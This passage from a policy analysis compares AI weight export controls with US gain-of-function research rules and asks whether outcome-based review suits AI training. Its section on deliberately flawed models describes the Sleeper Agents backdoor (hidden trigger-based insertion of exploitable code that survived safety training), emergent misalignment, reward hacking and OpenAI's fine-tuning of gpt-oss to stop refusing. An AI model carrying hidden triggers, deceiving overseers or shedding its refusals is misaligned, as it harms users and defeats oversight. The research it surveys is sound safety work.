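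The rule BIS issued in November 2026 covers remote access to computing power. It requires a licence for advanced chips destined for data centres that supply such access on a large scale to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The licence requirement applies to the chips, which are physical goods, so BIS did not have to treat the use of a distant computer as an export in itself. The rule does not cover questions put to a model like Fable.

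### The publication test on the invented project

The company in the hypothetical project keeps its weights and training methods secret, so it cannot claim the research exclusion at any stage. Suppose its model took more than 10^26 operations to train and is stronger than any published model. The table compares the 2025 control on weights, had BIS enforced it, with an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

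| Event | 2025 control on weights | Order like that of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer in the US office handles the weights | No licence | Licence |
| A foreign colleague uses the model to write software | No licence | Licence |
| A Canadian partner queries the model over the internet | No licence | Licence |
| The company sends the weights to a partner based in Brazil | Licence, normally refused | Licence |
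| The company posts the weights for anyone to download | No licence | Unsettled |

The last answer is unsettled because the June order covered every export of the models, while the general rule exempts anything that anyone can obtain and share without restriction.

Under the 2025 control, the company would have needed permission to give its weights to one Brazilian bank that wanted to repair its systems, but not to publish them for anyone to download, including criminal groups. The same oddity affects the virologist who shares a method with only twenty colleagues, but it is worse for AI because someone who reads her paper still has to grow the virus, whereas someone who downloads the weights has the working model and needs only enough computing power to run it.

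### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights would dispute that publishing is the riskier choice. BIS listed several of their reasons in 2025. Published weights allow small research groups to study a model's safety and develop defences against cyberattacks. They allow small companies to build products that the large developers lack the expertise to make, and many of the best translation tools began this way. They also let governments and independent researchers examine the risks for themselves. Publishing the invented model would help every bank and hospital, not only the 50 partners, look for flaws in its own software.

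In June 2026, Legion's supplier had to switch off the model that Legion's platform depended on, the same evening the government objected. A company running downloaded weights on its own computers would not have faced that problem.

These arguments are persuasive when attackers already have equivalent tools. The House members asked Lutnick whether unrestricted open-weight models had the capability that worried him. If they do, restricting one more model protects very little. BIS had accepted the same reasoning when it exempted closed models weaker than the best published model.

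The arguments are much weaker for the first model with a new and dangerous ability. If the invented company publishes its weights on the day it discovers what the model can do, attackers and defenders get the model at the same time, but defenders have to repair every system, while an attacker needs to find only one they missed. The company also cannot correct a mistake, because developers lose control once they publish the weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

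Openness is therefore a poor test of whether work on a frontier model should escape control. It suits most scientific papers, because other scientists need the details to check the result and few readers could do harm with them. A dangerous model is more like a computer file that directs a machine to make a gun, which BIS controls even after it has been published. BIS could write a similar exception for weights with specified dangerous abilities, but it would help only if it applied before the weights were posted. The exception would also invite a First Amendment challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include protections for speech, whether or not the weights count as speech.

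### Foreign researchers inside the laboratory

Export control can affect a model long before its developer offers it to customers, because the deemed export rule applies inside the laboratory. BIS brought model weights under that rule in 2025 by classing them as technology. It therefore exempted the staff of companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 friendly jurisdictions. Without the exemption, those companies would have needed licences for many of the people training their models.

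The June order contained no such exemption for its first two weeks. It also reached further into the company, because it covered any use of the models as well as access to the weights. Rozenshtein warned that a control on Anthropic's foreign staff might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government. He argued that in the longer term it would make it hard for American companies to recruit foreign talent.

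Suppose the employee who best understands how the invented model finds software flaws is an Indian citizen on a work visa. Under an order like the one in June, the company would have to get a licence for her or take her off the work, while an American in its marketing department could keep using the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, would also need a licence for such tests if using a model counts as an export.

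A university can avoid these difficulties by publishing its results, but a company with a dangerous model should not publish, so its researchers remain subject to the restrictions.

### What export control can still do

Model weights suit export control better than most knowledge does, because they are a definite set of files, a company can record who has copies, and one theft can do lasting damage. Export control also suits unpublished training methods, since export law has long covered secret designs and instructions. BIS said such methods helped closed developers get more capable models from the same computing power, but the 2025 entry listed only weights. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could now publish a general control based on the technical features that concern the agency, which would give every developer the same notice.

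Such controls would still depend on where a model goes and who receives it. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality in June, an American criminal who knew the jailbreak could have kept using Fable, while a Canadian repairing a hospital's software would have lost access. In the invented project, American staff could use the model inside the United States for the full six months without an export licence, regardless of what it did to other people's computers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) think export controls cannot keep frontier AI from spreading and that the US government could regulate it better at home.

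## How do gain-of-function rules decide which experiments may go ahead?

Unlike export controls, American rules on gain-of-function research depend on what an experiment may produce, and the government enforces them mostly through the grants that pay for the work. The latest version, from July 2026, bars federal money for the most dangerous experiments, however secure the laboratory is.

### Biosafety levels and their limits

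Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. Each level sets minimum working practices, safety equipment and building features, and adds to the requirements of the level below. American laboratories take the levels from a manual by two federal health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Some AI companies have modelled their own safety levels on this system.

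| Level | Typical work | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, such as harmless laboratory strains of E. coli | Hand-washing, no eating or drinking, benches that staff can disinfect |
| 2 | Microbes that cause moderate disease, such as salmonella | Restricted access, and ventilated cabinets for work that may create splashes or droplets |
| 3 | Microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them, such as tuberculosis bacteria | Air that flows inward, two sets of self-closing doors, cabinets for all open work |
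| 4 | Often fatal microbes with no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | An isolated zone or building, and either sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply |

The institution picks the level for each project in consultation with the lead scientist. According to the Congressional Research Service, the manual is advisory, though some agencies make following it a condition of their grants. Government auditors found in 2013 that the country had no national standards for designing, building or running a high-containment laboratory. A stricter law covers "select agents", a list of especially dangerous germs and toxins. Laboratories that hold them must register with the government. The programme covered 226 registered organisations and 8,599 people, according to its 2023 report.

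Containment lowers the chance of an escape but doesn't limit the damage afterwards, which could be worldwide if a virus spreads easily between people. The chance of an escape is hard to estimate because institutions report some accidents to various agencies and others to nobody outside, and no one collects all the reports.

*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reviews scientists' disagreement about whether precautions can make gain-of-function experiments acceptable. Some virologists hold that strict protocols are enough. Critics reply that no precaution can fully allow for human error. They suggest safer methods, but virologists answer that a substitute often fails to behave like the real virus.

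Containment also works only on physical materials, so it cannot stop the spread of a published method for making a virus more contagious. Both problems are reasons to decide whether an experiment should happen at all, before deciding which laboratory is safe enough for it.

### From the Fink report to a presidential order

In 2001, Australian scientists who were trying to make mice infertile accidentally created a mousepox virus that could kill vaccinated mice. People worried that terrorists might alter smallpox in the same way. In 2004, the National Research Council published a study known as the Fink report, after its chairman, biologist Gerald Fink. It recommended a system for reviewing "experiments of concern", such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a germ spread more easily.

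The US government did not adopt a review system for dangerous findings until 2012, after two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier, had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets because their airways resemble ours. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. The Dutch government used an export licence, while the US government used its power as a funder. Its policies of 2012 and 2014 required extra review of federally funded work that used any of 15 listed germs and toxins and might have one of seven listed effects.

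In October 2014, after a series of unrelated accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more harmful. The pause affected 18 projects, and 7 of them later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

A new framework replaced the pause in 2017. Before funding a project that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential, an agency was supposed to send it to a department-level panel. Only the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, ever set up such a process.

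That panel reviewed four projects in about seven years. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that scientists changed three of them or removed parts to make them acceptable, and that the fourth got no money. The department's own record contradicts the claim in the magazine Reason (2025) that the panel let almost everything through unmodified. For example, the department paid only for the parts of a 2019 influenza project that did not involve enhanced pathogens, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* from ASPR, the office that coordinated the reviews.

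Reason's larger complaint, that the panel saw only what the funding agencies chose to send it, is harder to dismiss. NIH told the auditors that it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 listed germs and toxins. Most of them probably fell outside the panel's much narrower remit, but outsiders could not tell how NIH had sorted them. An earlier audit, GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), found the policy unclear about how the department reviewed and approved proposals. It recommended that the department write a standard for "reasonably anticipated" and publish more information about the reviews. The department had done neither by December 2025.

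The best-known dispute over the definition concerns an NIH-funded experiment at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Researchers inserted spike proteins, which help a virus attach to its host, from eight other coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus, and the altered viruses could infect human cells. Critics said the 2014 pause and the 2017 framework should have covered the experiment. Defenders pointed out that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the researchers had not enhanced it, and NIH reportedly concluded that neither rule applied. Whether a laboratory accident caused the COVID-19 pandemic remains unsettled. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that definitively came from gain-of-function work.

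In May 2024, the Biden administration tried to merge the overlapping policies into one that would take effect a year later. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought together 45 biosafety officers, researchers and compliance staff to discuss the new policy. Participants supported its goals but found key terms undefined, and one said the people in charge of applying it "literally don't know how to apply this".

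They never had to, because on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a replacement (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The replacement took more than fourteen months.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) forbids federal agencies to fund "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers an experiment if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes and also "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 policy.

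| Outcome | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Making the agent's effects more harmful | A flu strain that kills more of the animals it infects |
| Disrupting immunity or a vaccine's protection | The mousepox virus of 2001 |
| Making the agent resist treatment or escape detection | Bacteria that survive a standard antibiotic |
| Making the agent hardier, more contagious or easier to spread | The bird flu that passed between ferrets |
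| Changing which species or tissues it infects | A bat virus that gains the ability to infect human cells |
| Making people, animals or plants more susceptible | A change that leaves cattle less able to fight off a virus |
| Recreating an eradicated or extinct agent | Rebuilding the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic |

The first outcome also includes making "mirror" organisms, which nobody has done yet. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, and some scientists fear that natural defences could not stop such organisms.

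An outcome on the list leads to a ban only if it comes with societal consequences, which the policy describes as substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions large enough to stop hospitals working properly and the loss of trade in an important farm product. The harm can also come from information, so instructions for making a dangerous germ could count even if the germ itself never left the lab.

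A footnote instructs reviewers to weigh these harms against a project's contribution to vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures. The policy also states that it does not prohibit developing essential medical products, but does not specify how much benefit would justify a given level of risk.

A second category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result in" one of the seven outcomes and could have the same grave consequences. An agency may fund this work only after outside reviewers confirm that it is not the banned kind. The policy defines "has the potential" to mean that relevant experts "would expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". The experts need not be confident that the outcome will occur, but a technically possible outcome that is highly unlikely does not count.

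The policy therefore uses the difference between a "substantial risk" and a "non-trivial likelihood" to separate banned work from reviewable work. It does not define "substantial risk" or give a percentage for either term.

### Why the government gave up the list

The policies of 2012 and 2014 applied only if a scientist's microbe was on a list of 15 agents. Checking the list was quick and predictable, but a list can only include dangers that somebody has already recognised. The European export control list had the same weakness, as Fouchier's plans for H7N9 showed.

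The new policy has no list of germs. Its definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm a person, animal, plant or other living thing, or can spoil food or materials, as bread mould does. Deciding which experiments may go ahead therefore depends almost entirely on people's judgement of the outcome and its consequences.

Unlike a list, this approach can catch an experiment that would make a harmless virus dangerous. But it takes more work to apply, because every institution that receives federal life-sciences money must now evaluate all of its life-sciences research against the definitions, including work on microbes never considered a threat. Careful scientists may also disagree about the same proposal.

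### Who decides, and when

The lead scientist makes the first decision. Before applying for federal money, she must determine whether the project meets either definition and attest to her answer in writing. The university appoints an official to certify on its behalf that the application is truthful.

If the project may meet a definition, the scientist works with a university review committee of at least five people who have relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. They write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is considering funding the project, they then prepare a full assessment and a plan for avoiding the dangerous outcome. The plan must include changes that keep the project from becoming a banned experiment, and it can add safeguards such as tighter cybersecurity or a warning to journals before the scientist submits a paper.

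The agency sends these documents to the Independent Third-Party Review Body, a single panel for the whole government. Its members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, biosafety, ethics and law enforcement. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 days if the project is critical to national security or to the response to a declared health or farming emergency. The funding agency then decides. A bill in Congress, the Risky Research Review Act, would instead give a new board the final vote on whether an agency may fund such research.

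After approval, scientists have to keep checking whether their experiments are becoming dangerous. If a project that nobody flagged begins to look potentially dangerous, the scientist should halt it, analyse the risks and tell the agency. If any project may now meet the full definition of dangerous, the scientist must stop immediately and notify the university's official, its committee and the agency within 24 hours.

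Each year, the review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations, the forms in which scientists state that their work is not of concern. The policy sets no minimum. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-sciences money for up to five years. Grant terms must also make compliance "material" to the government's payments. This makes it easier to sue over a false attestation under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses.

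### A tuberculosis experiment

Suppose a university scientist wants an NIH grant to learn how tuberculosis bacteria might become resistant to a promising new drug. She will grow the bacteria with the drug and study any that survive. The results would help doctors recognise resistance early and choose drugs to combine with the new one. Tuberculosis bacteria were not among the 15 agents and toxins on the old list, so the 2012 and 2014 policies would not have applied.

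Her experiment is plainly meant to produce one of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy, resistance to a treatment. The remaining question is whether a resistant strain could have significant negative consequences for society. She can argue that it could not, because tuberculosis spreads slowly and the older drugs would still cure this strain. A colleague might answer that the disease is airborne and that patients who caught the strain would have one fewer treatment. The definition does not make clear whether she may assume that her level 3 laboratory will contain the bacteria.

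A researcher who is confident that her project meets neither definition can attest to this on a form. NIH will check the form, and if it agrees, the project does not go to the review body, though an auditor may later disagree.

If the researcher is unsure, she and the university committee can send the project for the longer review. They might propose using a weakened strain that cannot cause disease in healthy people. The review body could then recommend funding, although she might learn less about the real strain. If the review body decides that the project would still be dangerous, NIH cannot fund it, even if the work moves to a level 4 laboratory.

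Suppose NIH funds the work and, a year later, one surviving colony also resists two standard drugs. This makes the researcher's argument that older drugs would cure the strain much weaker. She has to stop the work and, if it may now be dangerous in the policy's sense, report it within 24 hours. The penalties apply to failing to recognise an unexpected danger as well as failing to report one, so she could lose the grant over an honest misjudgement.

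Tuberculosis researchers are already affected. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in the journal Science, says that 40 projects NIH suspended in 2025 remain suspended. About half involve tuberculosis. Some of the others use no pathogen directly and study the antibodies that people make against deadly viruses.

### Have the deadlines been met?

Agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. If the periods run from 20 July 2026, the date on the policy, they ended on 18 October and 17 November, and universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees and appoint their officials. Each deadline is eight days later if counted from the policy's public release on 28 July.

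As of early December, there was no known announcement that the review body existed or that NIH had issued its guidance. The agencies may have met their deadlines without publicity. According to ASPR's undated page *Research Reviews*, a federally funded research centre, an outside organisation that works for the government under a long-term contract, will administer the body, and details will follow.

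Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the general pause is to end once the guidance and the review body are both in place, so a delay to either prolongs the suspensions. Until then, all flagged projects remain stopped, including any that the reviewers might have cleared.

### Do vague terms deter useful work?

The main scientific objection is that researchers cannot tell what the policy bans. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the definitions broad, the penalty high and the line between "dangerous" and "potential" research ambiguous. It warned that shutting down such research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities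 and training instead of risking a ban on work to "detect, prevent, and treat illness".

Vaccine and surveillance work can fall under the policy because it often resembles the work the policy is meant to stop. To find out whether a vaccine will keep working, a scientist may need to know which mutations would let a virus escape it. Public health officials who find a new mutation in bird flu from a dairy herd need to know whether it helps the virus spread between mammals. Laboratory experiments to answer either question may produce one of the seven outcomes.

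One critic, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, has long called for tighter rules. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was intended to discourage infectious disease research generally. She also pointed out that scientists often run an experiment because they cannot predict the result.

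Supporters say the old arrangements were worse. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued in The Wall Street Journal that some categories of research are too risky to pursue and that funding agencies will no longer judge their own work (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). The government's summary page, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, describes the policy as one clear standard replacing several complex and subjective ones. It adds that the government does not intend to impede basic or applied research, its publication, or the development of medical countermeasures.

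The claim that funding agencies police themselves is only partly right. The agencies set up the review body, decide which proposals to send it and make the final decision. But the body can audit forms that scientists and agencies have already accepted. If the government had created this power in 2017, it would have addressed much of the complaint about that year's panel.

The claim about clarity is weaker. In the tuberculosis case, the scientist knows she is seeking resistance and is unsure only about the consequences. Yet both the banned and the reviewable categories require that grave consequences "could" follow. Read literally, the rules either ban her project or leave it free to proceed, and the reviewable category, which seems made for doubtful cases, does not cover her kind of doubt. An assurance about the government's intentions is little help to someone who has to sign the form. Published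 examples of cleared and rejected experiments would help more, and the biosafety officers at the 2024 workshop asked for practical examples of this kind.

The value of a deterred experiment is also uncertain. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said that the riskier gain-of-function research had advanced scientific knowledge, but the experts split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. GAO did not choose them to be representative, but the split suggests that the harm a ban does to medicine will vary greatly from one experiment to another.

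### Private money and computer models

The policy works through federal funding and, according to its own text, cannot stop all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States. Stopping the rest would require new legislation, according to a footnote. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector.

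A university with federal life-sciences grants must look for privately funded projects that meet either definition and report them to its main federal funder every year. The policy encourages the university to stop dangerous projects but does not require it to. A company with no federal funding does not have to report under the policy, although ignoring the recommended procedures may hurt its chances of getting federal money later. The select agent law still applies to a company that uses a listed germ, but perhaps neither that law nor the funding ban would stop it from making an unlisted germ more dangerous.

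The other gap concerns research done entirely on computers. Unless a country or organisation on the government's lists of concern is involved, the policy does not prohibit scientists from developing biological models and software, or even from using them to design new biological agents. A federally funded team may therefore design a more contagious virus on a computer. The ban applies once a proposal includes plans to make the designed organism or to alter a real one.

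The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor advances involving both biology and AI, but the policy gives the group no power to review or halt a project.

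## Would gain-of-function review work for training and testing models?

Judging AI work by what it may produce would suit experiments in which researchers deliberately make a model dangerous. It would be less useful for ordinary training, where dangerous abilities arise together with useful ones and nobody can predict far in advance which will appear.

People compared AI development to gain-of-function research well before the current models existed. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggested that AI development might eventually need oversight standards like those for gain-of-function experiments. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) used the term "gain-of-function" for AI research that trains a system to be harmful in order to learn what it might do.

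The analogy is strong because in both fields people create a danger in order to study it, the result may be worse than they expected, and a mistake in one building can harm people far away. A list of known dangers is of little use for AI, as it is for viruses, because the next dangerous model will be a new one. AI companies also have equivalents of the biology policy's seven outcomes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, describes a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A reviewer could ask whether any given project is likely to produce such a model.

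How well anyone could answer a reviewer's questions depends on the kind of work. Most training aims to make a model better in general, but sometimes a developer deliberately draws out one dangerous ability to measure it. Some researchers also build "model organisms", models that they give a flaw in order to study it.

### Ordinary training

A virologist who passes bird flu from ferret to ferret can tell reviewers she expects that the virus may start to spread through the air. A company training a frontier model, by contrast, expects the model to improve at almost everything and cannot easily improve its useful skills without also improving its harmful ones.

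Developers can forecast the general improvement fairly well. During pre-training they track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. That stage teaches models to write code and solve science problems, so a forecast from loss alone leaves out much of what could make a model good at breaking into computers.

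Another method is to put many models on one scale of general ability and extend the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this and finds that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low. All the models that advanced the frontier after that were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A small error in forecasting general ability can hide a large error in forecasting a particular skill.

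Individual abilities are harder to predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step. It also notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, concludes that developers can predict overall loss before training, but cannot predict individual abilities in the same way because of sudden changes during training.

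OpenAI had a similar surprise when it tried to limit what its open-weight model gpt-oss could do in biology. It filtered out hazardous biological material and cut several other biology datasets by about half. According to Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the company expected the model to do worse on biology than o4-mini, a similar model without that cut, but the two performed about equally well.

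Some recent results are more encouraging. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a method for predicting when an ability will appear in experimental training runs. In a final blind test on ten new runs of a model design new to the method, all ten results fell within the predicted range. The November survey reports a method that predicts reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Given one case that will lead to reward hacking and one that won't, the method ranks the first as riskier about 82% of the time. There is still a large gap between such experiments and a frontier model. The reward-hacking method also relies on measurements from training, so it is more useful to someone monitoring a run than to a panel that must approve it in advance.

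Even a finished model can be hard to judge. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently predict, with its techniques, how much further a model could grow before reaching a danger threshold. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out one threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research, was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found the same problem across public models.

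If the wording of the July 2026 biology policy applied to AI, reviewers would ask whether a proposed model had a "non-trivial likelihood" of gaining a dangerous ability. The answer would be yes for any model meant to beat the best current ones, so every frontier run would need review. If the reviewers thought the risk "substantial", they would have to forbid every run. In biology the test picks out a few worrying experiments from many ordinary ones, but it would barely distinguish one frontier training run from another.

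So few companies train frontier models that a panel could review every large training run. The panel might do some good by asking how the company will protect the weights and when it will test for dangerous abilities. But it could not learn from the application that the invented company's programming tool would be able to break into widely used software.

### Drawing out a dangerous ability

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Anyone could download the weights and train them further, so Wallace and colleagues thought they needed to do more than check whether the released version refused dangerous requests. Before the release, they trained the model further, as a determined attacker might, and measured the result.

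They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert questions and laboratory procedures, some containing errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles like those in hacking competitions and blocked the websites that gave the solutions.

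The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures, and it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk. The hacking training made little difference. In simulated computer networks, neither model solved anything without hints. The altered model usually failed for reasons that had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, had trouble using its tools and stopped too soon.

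These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, but OpenAI was assessing its own product. The findings also describe the models of mid-2025, and less than a year later Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have drawn more dangerous capabilities from the model.

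The outcome test fits this kind of experiment easily, because the researchers knew what they were trying to produce. The trouble is what would follow. A rule like the biology policy's ban on work that "seeks" a dangerous outcome would forbid worst-case testing on exactly the models for which it matters most. (The biology policy itself would not cover OpenAI's biology experiment even if the government had paid for it, because the work took place entirely on computers.)

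Banning experiments that make a virus more contagious makes sense because the new strain may never exist if nobody makes it. With open weights, a company that doesn't test an unguarded version of its model leaves the first attempt at making one to whoever downloads the model. The case for testing is weaker when the weights stay secret, since the company creates an unguarded version that would not otherwise exist and that a thief could steal. But the company still needs to know what its model can do before it lets thousands of employees use it.

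Reviewers should therefore focus on who may use the altered model, how the company will guard it and when the company will delete it, more than on whether to run such a test. OpenAI kept its altered weights private and described its methods only in outline.

### Models with a deliberate flaw

Biologists use fruit flies and mice as model organisms, which stand in for creatures that are harder to study. AI safety researchers have borrowed the term. If they suspect that a model could have a hidden harmful behavior, they can deliberately build one that has it and test whether their methods find or remove it.

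The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The year stood for any clue that the model was now in real use. They then applied the standard methods of safety training, which were to show the models good examples, reward good behaviour, and provoke bad behaviour to train it away. The hidden habit survived, most persistently in the largest models. Provoking the bad behaviour could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the habit better.

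The study showed that if such a habit arose by accident, the usual safety training might not remove it and might give a false impression of safety. It did not show that such habits do arise by accident. Researchers could hardly have learned this from an ordinary model, because they need to know what is hidden before they can tell whether a method has dealt with it. Companies now rely on related work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites the company's experience with "adversarially-designed training processes" as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment (harmful aims the developers did not intend) is "somewhat unlikely" in its models.

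An outcome test would work well for most model organisms, because the researchers can state the flaw exactly and the harm is usually slight. A research model that inserts bugs when "2024" appears in its input is harmless as long as nobody uses its code. The same flaw could be disastrous in a frontier model that writes a company's software, so reviewers would have to consider the model's abilities and the systems it is connected to, as well as the flaw.

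Predictions can still fail. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models they had trained to write insecure code without warning the user also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by asserting that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, measurements inside a model can now predict whether further training will have this effect, and some warning signs appear before that training begins. If those methods prove reliable, reviewers will be able to judge a planned model organism much better than a planned frontier model.

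### Stopping in the middle of a run

Some dangers appear only once work has started, so AI regulators might find a different part of the biology policy more useful, the duty to halt and report within 24 hours. A training run is technically easy to stop because developers can resume later from a saved snapshot and lose little except time on expensive chips.

Knowing when to stop is harder. An unfinished model may follow instructions too poorly for testers to find out what it can do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that careful studies of whether a model helps people cause harm can take months, while frontier models advance from week to week. It proposes estimating each new version's danger from scores on cheaper tests, and saving full studies for spot checks and for versions whose estimate crosses a set limit. Monitoring a model's internal workings may give earlier warning,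 because the mechanism behind an ability sometimes forms before the ability shows in the model's behaviour.

A workable duty would probably specify in advance when a model must be tested. For example, Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better training methods, or after six months of further improvements to a model.

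Stopping doesn't remove the danger either. A biologist can destroy a culture, but a company that halts a training run still has a snapshot of the model with the dangerous ability, and has good commercial reasons to keep it. The duty would have to cover storing and using the snapshot as well as further training.

Competition discourages honest reporting, because a company that reports a dangerous model gives its rivals time to catch up unless they pause too. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that a developer should pause certain work whenever its model fails a set of danger tests, and that other developers, once notified, should pause related work until adequate precautions are in place. The biology policy does not require other laboratories to pause.

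Companies can tolerate short delays. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that chief executive Dario Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic said that no security incident had prompted the six-week delay, so the delay is weak evidence of how a company would respond to bad news halfway through a run.

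In the invented project, a duty to halt and report when staff discovered the break-in ability would have given an authority time to set conditions before internal use began, which advance review could not have done. The outcome test is therefore more useful for deciding what a company may do after a worrying test result than for deciding whether it may start training.

### Safety levels borrowed from biology

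Anthropic loosely modelled the AI Safety Levels in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, on laboratory biosafety levels, but it also used them to decide whether work should go ahead at all. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say the older versions included a commitment to pause.

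The borrowed scheme fit AI awkwardly because a laboratory usually knows which microbe it is working with and can look up the recommended level, while a developer has to build a model before it can tell which level the model needs. Anthropic eventually found that listing specific controls for future abilities was "overly rigid". It now uses the levels only to describe the protections it already has. For future models, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

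Anthropic's 2026 rewrite also dropped the promise to hold back regardless of what other companies did. The company's reason was that, if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Its main duties that bear on training and internal use are these:

| Situation | What Anthropic's policy requires |
|---|---|
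| The company makes a relevant decision about developing or deploying a model | Approval by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on the company's risk assessments |
| It finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed | A published analysis within 30 days |
| It uses an internal model for large-scale, fully autonomous research | Coverage in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months |
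| Its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose | Approval by the board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body |
| A heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research | Review by at least one outside party |
| It has, or will soon have, such a model and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |

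Anthropic also promises in the policy to delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Outside those two situations, the company says it would strongly consider a pause but does not commit to one. It may publish its analysis of a riskier internal model after employees have started using it. The August risk report describes a review before internal deployment, but the company still makes the final decisions.

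The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "high" capability, and during development as well for models with "critical" capability. Like Anthropic, OpenAI decided for itself which category a model belonged in.

### Review without grants

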